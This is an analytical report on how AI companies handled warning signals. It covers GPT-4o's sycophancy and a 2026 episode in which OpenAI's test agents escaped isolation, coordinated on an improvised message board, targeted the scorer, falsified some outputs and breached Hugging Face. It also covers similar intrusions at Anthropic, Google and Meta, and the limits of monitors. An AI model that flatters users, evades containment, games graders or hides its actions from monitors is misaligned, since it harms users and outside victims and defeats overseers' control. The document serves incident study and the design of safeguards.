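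A larger test would not have helped. If 48% of users would prefer the new version to the old one if the new version didn't flatter them, and the flattery raises this to 55%, a test with 1,000 comparisons shows a clear win for the new version, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 comparisons the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, but the team still doesn't know that only 48% would prefer the new version without the flattery.

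The training had made the problem worse, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were both a reward signal and one of the A/B measures. If users reward flattery, the training produces more of it, and the result then appears as progress in the A/B test. The offline evaluations came from a different source but did not test for sycophancy, so their agreement with the A/B test added little evidence. In the review, only the expert testers judged the conversations in some other way.

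Usage figures had a similar flaw. By April, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most. A rise in daily use could therefore include the people who were doing badly, although the finding does not show that heavy use causes harm, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more.

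### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI published its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this response "relatively thin". He was much happier with the post-mortem published three days later, which he compared to a good report on a technical outage.

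OpenAI made its more important promises in that second post. It would formally treat behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as a possible reason to block a launch, and it would act on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give spot checks more weight in the final decision. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even small updates with their known limitations.

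OpenAI did build the sycophancy test. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the AI model that replaced GPT-4o that August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5 and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the training and the tests relied on similar graders, GPT-5 may have improved most on the kinds of flattery that those graders detect. An independent check would need people or software not involved in the training.

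It is harder to tell whether behaviour can now block a launch, because companies seldom publicise versions they decide not to release. (The releases that test results stopped in 2026 are discussed later.) The release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 provides some evidence. A month earlier, OpenAI had introduced evaluations for mental health and emotional reliance, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant, the more conversational version, did slightly worse on both than the 3 October version, though better than the August version. Early A/B measurements pointed to a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating.

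This is consistent with the promise, which was to weigh such problems rather than stop for every small decline. The company also disclosed the declines, as it had said it would. But outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was sound without knowing what the tests contain and how large a decline would have stopped the launch. Willison complained that the addendum gives "vanishingly little detail" about the tests beyond category names.

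OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please users. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four unnamed employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December Altman asked for "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback of the kind that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. It also reports that Altman believes the company has mitigated the worst effects. He may be right, but an independent measure of sycophancy is now more necessary because the pressure on the other metrics is again towards approval.

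### Acting on an impression

Testers often feel that something is off, and a company that blocked every update for that reason would release almost nothing. Like objections to a shuttle launch, such warnings can be informative even if most of them are false alarms. Some impressions also reflect only taste or habit. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend, although outside experts judged it safer. OpenAI's post-mortem gives no count of earlier updates that felt off to testers but turned out fine, so the testers' success in April is little evidence of how reliable they usually are.

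OpenAI also argues that tests cannot catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. HH was fully live for only about three days before the rollback began, which seems to favour releasing and correcting quickly. The argument is weaker because GG, the late March version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Although public complaints had exposed HH's flagrant sycophancy within a weekend, the rollback made a milder form of it the default again.

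The delay may have mattered. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from a list of cases how many would have happened anyway, and HH was available too briefly to account for most of them. But a rollback cannot undo this kind of harm, so quick correction is a weaker safeguard here than for a coding error.

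A team can turn testers' impressions into a quick test instead of ignoring them or letting them block a launch. In April 2025, testers who found HH too validating could have written 200 bad business ideas, given them to HH and the previous version, and counted how often each praised them. If praise had risen from 20% to 50%, the difference would have been far too large to put down to chance, and the people at the launch meeting would have had a measurement that supported the testers' impression.

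OpenAI did something similar later, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar and staff began counting verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this alarming at the time. When such words became more frequent in GPT-5.4, a second analysis traced them to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. A reward signal for the Nerdy style had favoured creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

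Counting uses of the word "goblin" took little effort and eventually led to the cause, but it measured only one small symptom of the overfamiliarity users had complained about. If the count had not risen, it would have been a mistake to conclude that the users were wrong.

*A written reason for overriding the testers* takes even less effort. It is useful only if the reason has to answer the objection. "Users preferred it" does not answer "it flatters them", because both can be true, and someone who has to write the reason down might notice this. After a year or two, reviewers could also use the file of reasons to see how often the testers had been right. The danger is that staff start pasting in the same sentence before every launch.

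*A staged release* exposes fewer people to a fault, but the A/B test was already a small release to real users. It did not reveal the fault because staff looked at ratings and usage, and a larger stage with the same measures would have failed too. An extra stage helps if participants can explain in their own words what bothers them, and if some of them use the chatbot in ways that might hurt them. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A partner testing code would be unlikely to notice that the system encourages a lonely person's delusions.

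OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 in two ways that did not expose users to it. It took real conversations with an earlier AI model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and checked those answers for violations of its policies. This method covers ordinary use well, but it cannot show how a person would have reacted to the new answer. For mental health and emotional reliance, OpenAI therefore ran long conversations with simulated users, whose messages changed in response to what GPT-5.5 wrote. These conversations can reveal a chatbot that gradually gives in to a user's false beliefs, but only if the simulated users include someone with such beliefs.

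## OpenAI and Hugging Face: warnings seen weeks before the breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

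OpenAI intended these agents to have no contact with the public internet or with one another. But its staff had seen agents make both kinds of contact more than six weeks before the breach, according to OpenAI's August *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a separate account on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

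In 2026, OpenAI's staff had direct observations, security alerts and a system outage, whereas GPT-4o's testers may have had little more than an impression that something was off. Vagueness therefore cannot explain why the 2026 signals failed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage at which the signal stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service, the first post on an improvised message board | Noticing |
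| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Probably passing on |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert, and responders find the board | Deciding: on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocks out the service, and responders find that agents have taken control of it | Interpreting: staff treat it as a damaged service |
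| 7 July | Evaluations resume after repairs | Deciding, on an incomplete interpretation |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Noticing, at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | Interpreting: OpenAI does not suspect its own agents |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Interpreting, for the same reason |
| 19 July | A new alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI | It gets through: responders begin stopping the runs that day |
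| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | It gets through |

OpenAI does not sort the signals by stage. The entry for 26 May is the least certain, because OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

### The message board in May and June

The agent that wrote the first note could not reach a file it needed, so it asked whether another agent had it. Others found the note and added their own. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a person saw the notes at the time. OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring, which automatically checks an AI model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. But it had focused this monitoring mainly on coding agents that its staff used, rather than on training and evaluation runs.

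A simple count of incidents might not have revealed the problem. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the AI model mainly responsible for the breach. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, had risen sharply.

Agents also used strangers' Hugging Face accounts without permission on 26 May, in an unrelated research workload. OpenAI has no evidence of a connection with the July breach. It does not say what the internal team did with its own observation of the board, but reports that in early July the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The observation may have stayed with the people running the training, or reached the leaders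 in a form that meant little to them.

The alert of 27 June concerned suspicious traffic on the research network, a familiar kind of alarm with a team to handle it. The team traced the traffic to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop, and heavy agent activity continued for another week. The responders also apparently missed that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before. OpenAI describes finding evidence of this only on 5 July.

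OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like a test that was going well. OpenAI's more general explanation is that new forms of agent behaviour "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Cooperation between agents in separate runs could be a security incident, a flaw in how OpenAI trained the AI model, or a bug in the test environment. Different specialists deal with each of these, and each could reasonably expect another to take charge.

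OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight can bias judgments of the on-call staff, since nobody on 27 June knew that agents would break into another company two weeks later. But the staff had good reason to pause the run without knowing that, because the test was meant to measure what a single agent can do, and scores no longer show this once agents share answers.

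### The repair

The outage on 4 July forced OpenAI to act. Over the next two days, responders took the damaged service offline, preserved its storage, removed the agents' shared login, blocked the routes they had exploited and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Evaluations resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt service. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the public internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

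This was single-loop learning, because the responders fixed the service but OpenAI still expected separate runs to stay separate. The repair also could not undo what the agents had learned. OpenAI had trained some of them while the first board and the forbidden internet access existed, and it now believes that this training reinforced their habit of improvising such channels. Someone who understood both the outage and the board might have asked whether the next agents would try again. The June responders had found the board, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand its significance when the evaluations restarted.

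This case only partly resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA. Shuttle managers knew about the eroded O-rings and had accepted them, whereas these leaders had not realised there was an anomaly.

### From the breach to the link

During the breach, agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code and data without OpenAI noticing. The attack largely subsided at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

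When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI thought of itself as a possible victim. The next day it asked whether its own data was safe, as a customer naturally would. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen login details that its responders had found, and learned that Hugging Face's evidence included the address of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI had asked on 17 July whether any of the hostile traffic was its own, the two companies might have made the link three days earlier, though OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the address.

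Those three days made no difference to Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out, but ExploitGym runs continued at OpenAI, and agents broke further into the company's own systems on 19 July. The alert that finally prompted action came at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. OpenAI does not explain why staff stopped the runs this time and not in June, but by 19 July the agents were deep inside its infrastructure, which any security team would recognise as an emergency.

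### Two employees' emails

At least one warning reached OpenAI's top executives. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach because they worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest AI models during tests. The reporters saw the messages. A photo caption in the Straits Times' reprint says executives told the employees that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

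According to an AI-generated summary in the same reprint, OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The summary is a weak source for the company's position, and the wording may not be OpenAI's own.

Employees noticed the warning signs, recorded them and passed them on by email, but the process failed at the deciding stage. An executive who replies that the schedule comes first has heard the warning and overruled it, so the headline is inaccurate in calling the employees ignored. Only the full exchange could show whether anyone weighed the risk before replying. The emails came to light only after a disaster, as the shuttle memos did, so they reveal little about how often OpenAI's executives dismiss good warnings.

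There is no indication that the two employees knew about the message board. Their complaint was broader and in a way more useful, because better monitoring of tests would have made every later signal more likely to be noticed. It might have exposed the board before the outage, and might have revealed before the breach that the agents had returned to the internet on 8 July.

### What the outside investigators found

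Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they analysed a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its AI models, and it could redact non-public information. They say that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

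The joint study confirms OpenAI's account of the weeks before the breach, but largely on OpenAI's word. Almost all the transcripts reviewed date from 7 July or later. In the one earlier transcript, an agent comes across a message board on about 26 June, which fits what OpenAI's responders found the next day. OpenAI's own investigation and its remedies were outside the agreed scope, so the study cannot show why the June run continued or whether OpenAI's fixes will work. The Decoder reports that METR would like independent investigators to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures address the root causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

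According to the study, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent refused to take part. Another noted the problem but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, others saw no way to do it, and some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. The agents were in some ways the best-placed observers, but they had no obvious way to reach a person, and OpenAI's plan of action does not mention giving them one. Such a channel would be easy to try, although agents that go along with their peers may not use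 it.

The two accounts differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. An AI reviewer assessed 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It judged that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not check these labels closely, and the motives overlap.

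Both accounts trace the behaviour partly to tasks that agents could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no AI model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Even if the answers were better hidden, an agent with an impossible task would still have a reason to target the scorer.

OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to falsify the record of an agent's actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log. OpenAI should say whether they do, because its remedy relies heavily on software that reads such records.

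### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI plans to tighten isolation and change training. It also plans two measures that concern warnings, a new escalation protocol and much wider use of chain-of-thought monitoring. The protocol's *severity triggers* will define which behaviours staff must escalate and the response to each. These behaviours include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The protocol will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who has the right to pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

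When monitoring surfaces concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

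Under this rule, a team at OpenAI would have to show that nothing is wrong before it could continue, whereas the engineers at Thiokol were overruled because they couldn't prove that something was. The rule also lets the people who receive an alarm stop the work themselves, without first passing the warning up the hierarchy.

The events of 19 July allow a rough check of the rule. If staff had been notified within 30 minutes of the 12:03 alert and had paused the runs within another 30, the runs would have stopped by 13:03. According to OpenAI's log, the agents had their deepest access to its own systems between 14:43 and 17:00. The rule would have prevented most of the damage from that access if someone had classed the alert as severe.

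For 27 June, the answer depends on what counts as a false alarm. The suspicious traffic was real, but it came from a test in which agents were supposed to attack things, so an engineer could in good faith call it a false alarm and let the run continue. The trigger for unauthorised coordination would prevent this, because the board would meet it whatever the test was about. But that trigger describes the last incident, and the next strange behaviour may not match any listed trigger.

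The rule could also disrupt research. Suppose a monitor reads 50,000 runs a day and wrongly pages staff for one in every 5,000, or ten a day. If staff can conclusively clear nine of the ten within half an hour, the rule still requires one needless pause every day. Researchers who lose work to these pauses will press for a looser reading of "conclusively" or a higher threshold for paging staff. OpenAI could guard against this by recording every page, why staff cleared it and what later turned out to be true.

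Much of the protocol was still a plan in August. OpenAI wrote that it "will" establish the triggers and clarify decision rights, and described the wider monitoring as partly in place. (A later section covers a pause that OpenAI ordered in September.) The company also said it was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the early signals. It gave no completion date, and it promised to use the results but did not commit to publishing them. The review matters more than most of the technical detail because only OpenAI can establish whom the May team told and why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue.

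### Would the new monitor have paged staff in time?

OpenAI claims the monitor it now uses would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The company does not explain how it tested this or give a false-alarm rate.

According to OpenAI's log, the first disclosure of internal data from Hugging Face came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so a page more than a day earlier would have had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July. Agents had been back on the internet since just after midnight on 8 July. A monitor could therefore have failed to flag them for two full days and still met the claimed timing.

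A monitor would also have had many chances to flag the agents. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted on it. If the monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each of them, and these chances were independent, the probability of at least one flag would have been 1 − 0.95⁵³, or about 93%. Assuming independence overstates this probability, because a monitor with no category for message boards might miss all 53 for the same reason. But the agents wrote openly about cheating and leaving the scope of their task, and they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning even when they tampered with other records. As long as agents leave their reasoning undisguised, a monitor that reads it has a large advantage over network alarms.

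In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a different reviewing system, from its commercial products, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested from the incident. OpenAI again gives no false-alarm rate, so the result is hard to interpret, since a monitor that flags everything would also have caught the breach.

OpenAI may also have tested the monitor on the same incident used to tune it. The company says it has used hindsight to improve its retrospective searches for the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If it tuned the monitor in the same way, success on the July records would be weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers had never seen, with its settings fixed beforehand.

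Even if the claim is correct, a page in the days before the breach would have come later than the warnings OpenAI's responders already had. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, they had an alert and knew about the message board. If staff had responded to a page in July as they did in June, they would have let the run continue. The new monitor helps mainly through the rule that comes with it, or by catching behaviour as early as the mid-May notes, if it can.

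### AI reviewers and unfamiliar failures

A chain-of-thought monitor is an AI model, so it may share the blind spots of the people who instruct it or add some of its own. Wijk and colleagues ran into this problem when they delegated most of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, because they had far too much material to read. An early search for deception missed the false outputs in the transcripts. After the researchers came across some examples, they searched specifically for tampering, which led them to the 96 cases, though it still missed others.

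In another case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. An AI reviewer's summary of the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer thought the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The researchers found no specific evidence that either reviewer was lying, but said they could not rule out deliberate deception in some of the analysis.

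Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied what AI models do when something that normally works suddenly fails. Three small models repeatedly called a tool set to fail at one of eight rates, from one in five calls to one in 10,000. Mao varied whether and when the models had to explain a failure, and measured the length of their explanations and their stated confidence.

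When the AI models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at about 28 words, when one call in 20 failed, and settled at 17 to 19 words at the lowest failure rates. So engagement did not collapse as failures became rare, although word count is a poor measure of understanding. Most relevant to monitoring, the models differed in whether they treated an identical failure as abnormal, mainly when nobody had asked them about it. This is consistent with Wijk and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers detected tampering more reliably once the instructions named it.

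Mao's evidence is limited. The AI models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and ran on a single laptop, so they were far weaker than anything a frontier developer would use as a monitor. They also encountered failures in their own work, whereas a monitor reviews someone else's. The three lowest failure rates produced no failures in the main run, so Mao added a second run with guaranteed failures. Any test of a monitor on rare events has the same problem. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 calls, a test of 1,000 calls has about a 90% chance of containing no example.

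An AI reviewer that recognises every problem can still be a bad monitor if it also rejects too much sound work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and each of these came with a customer review that revealed the error. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its own checking, from no account to a long one that claimed to have verified everything, while keeping the recommendation and the evidence the same. They also varied whether labels showed which restaurant each review described.

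The AI reviewers became more suspicious as the confident accounts they read grew more detailed. Across 4,551 judgements, they caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but the share of correct recommendations rejected by the most susceptible reviewer rose from 58% to 96% as detail increased. Across all five reviewers, each of the three steps up in detail raised the odds of a wrongful rejection by about 44%, or roughly threefold overall. Labelling the reviews reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

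The reviewers' sensitivity stayed the same while their decision threshold moved. Three AI models with openly available weights accounted for most of the shift, and the thresholds of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed. The choice of model may therefore determine whether a monitor is usable under a rule that requires a pause unless staff can show that an alarm is false. A threshold that depends on the length of the record would be especially troublesome at OpenAI, where a single agent's transcript often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process.

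These results may not carry over directly. The accounts in the experiment were short texts written from templates to defend a recommendation, while a chain-of-thought monitor reads an agent's own reasoning, where in July the agent often admitted to cheating. Chen and colleagues also note that the errors in their experiment were never concealed, so the near-perfect detection rate doesn't measure how well reviewers catch hidden ones. None of the five AI reviewers was OpenAI's monitor, and newer AI models may have different thresholds.

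OpenAI could test its monitor by planting unusual cases, as suggested earlier for estimating throughput. People outside the monitoring team would choose the cases, spelling some out in the agent's reasoning and leaving others visible only in its actions. They would then count how many planted cases led to a page, how many harmless runs did, and how often staff who received a correct page stopped the run. The last count would have been the most informative here, because on 27 June the alert worked but the run continued.

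## Intrusions by AI agents that were discovered or disclosed late in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old test logs for anything similar, and by the next day it had found three intrusions into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

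Meta, Google and the Australian government announced further intrusions over the next two months. The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta all arose in tests built by Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that measures how well AI models can hack. The Australian case involved an OpenAI agent working on a research question.

In the table, the discovery date is the day the developer learned of the intrusion. Where a company gave only a month, the interval is a range.

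| Episode | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice of the victim | Notice to public disclosure | Discovery to public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, three incidents | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days for two victims; a third not yet reached on 30 July | 3 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | About 6 to 8 months | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | About 2 to 3 months | Unknown | Unknown | About 7 weeks |
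| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably about a week |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days | At least 43 days |

Meta's last figure relies on Irregular's statement that it told all "relevant labs" in late July. The Medicare row uses Australian dates. The intrusion happened on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August but may have found it earlier.

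Anthropic and Google learned of their incidents within about a week of each other. Anthropic told the public almost immediately, and Google did so on 18 September, after a newspaper asked.

### The belief in a sealed test

In Irregular's tests, an AI model had to find hidden information in the network of an invented company. According to Anthropic's instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company had known the connection was open. One invented company shared its name with a real website, and some AI models attacked that website.

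The working assumption was that nothing in these tests could affect the outside world. Reviewers therefore expected a good test to produce a log full of attacks, and had little reason to check whether the targets were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

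Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Anthropic does not say how large its sample was. The reviewer would also have had to recognise the real target, which usually appeared late in a run, often after hundreds of steps.

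Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* similarly argues in the company's defence that its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that existing monitoring software also flags most of the permitted attacks. This explains why a wrongful attack is hard to tell apart from the permitted ones. It is a weaker excuse for missing the open connection, because in a sealed test any contact with a public address is a discrepancy, whatever the AI model does next. Anthropic lists checking all internet routes before the test among the measures that could have helped.

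Such a check works only if both companies agree that the test has no internet access. Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular did not fully agree on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically did have internet access. If that is right, each side may have had a consistent understanding of the test that nobody compared with the other side's.

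The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute began an evaluation on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute took three days to discover the problem, whereas Anthropic took months. A team that knows its agents are online has an obvious reason to watch their traffic, but this is only one case, and news of the Hugging Face breach had probably put testers on alert.

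The false belief about the connection affected the AI models as well as the staff, because Anthropic had written it into the models' instructions. Claude Mythos 5, the model in what Anthropic considers the most worrying incident, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece in a later alignment assessment, without the preceding context, they were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system.

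One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, made the same mistake. When Anthropic tested it on the old incidents, it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the written argument that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's planned monitoring could fail the same way when an agent's reasoning contains a plausible excuse.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the new wording makes using it a violation, while the old wording gives an AI model, or a monitor, a reason to explain away evidence that it is open.

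### What a search of old logs can miss

Anthropic's first search covered the runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. An AI agent conducted the search and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator that had also examined the Hugging Face breach. They showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a fourth intrusion in January.

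Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. The wider search depended much less on assumptions about which tests were sealed. But Claude made the final judgements, so METR's independent investigation is a valuable check. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

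Based on the first search, Anthropic also concluded in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the AI models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that conclusion and says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the setting was real, its behaviour did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now identifies two faults across the incidents: biased reasoning and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

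Anthropic attributes the early error partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Putting speed first was reasonable, because the victims needed to know in July that someone had been in their systems but could wait to learn why the AI model had done it.

Anthropic handled the deciding stage well. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, as soon as it found transcripts suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet and before it had confirmed an intrusion. OpenAI's on-call staff had more evidence on 27 June and let their run continue. But Anthropic's decision was easier because OpenAI's announcement had just shown what such traffic could lead to.

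Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased AI models for longer than internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of the training, with new software that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Some high-risk training remained paused until staff could review it.

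### A contractor between developer and victim

Anthropic told Irregular, a contractor it shared with other developers, about the intrusions on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website, and it told Google at the end of the month. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular too. Using the same contractor had exposed several developers to the same fault, but it also meant that competitors were warned within days.

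The public found out much later. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. Irregular left each customer to make its own announcement, and says it timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". The Record notes that Irregular's account does not specify how many incidents occurred, though Irregular was the organisation best placed to count them. The company had earlier declined to say whether there were more than developers had announced. As a contractor, it had obvious reasons to protect its customers' confidence.

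Irregular and Anthropic could both have noticed the problem earlier. Irregular built the test environment, and Anthropic found the intrusions once it searched transcripts it already had. Time was short, as Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Meta's spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is safer, because a developer that regards containment as the contractor's job has little reason to read its own logs.

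It is less clear who had to tell the victims. Anthropic contacted them itself, and Google says its security team did too. OpenAI says the affected parties in its case were notified, but not who notified them. Irregular says it "ensured" that affected parties were notified. It also says that different AI models had targeted the same real site, so the site's owner could have received several notices, or none if each company assumed that another had sent one.

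Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, define the permitted targets and monitor runs continuously. The published list does not specify who informs a victim or how quickly. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it and its testers notify each other and escalate incidents.

### Disclosure after a journalist's question

Meta released its statement the same day The Information, a technology publication, reported the intrusion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

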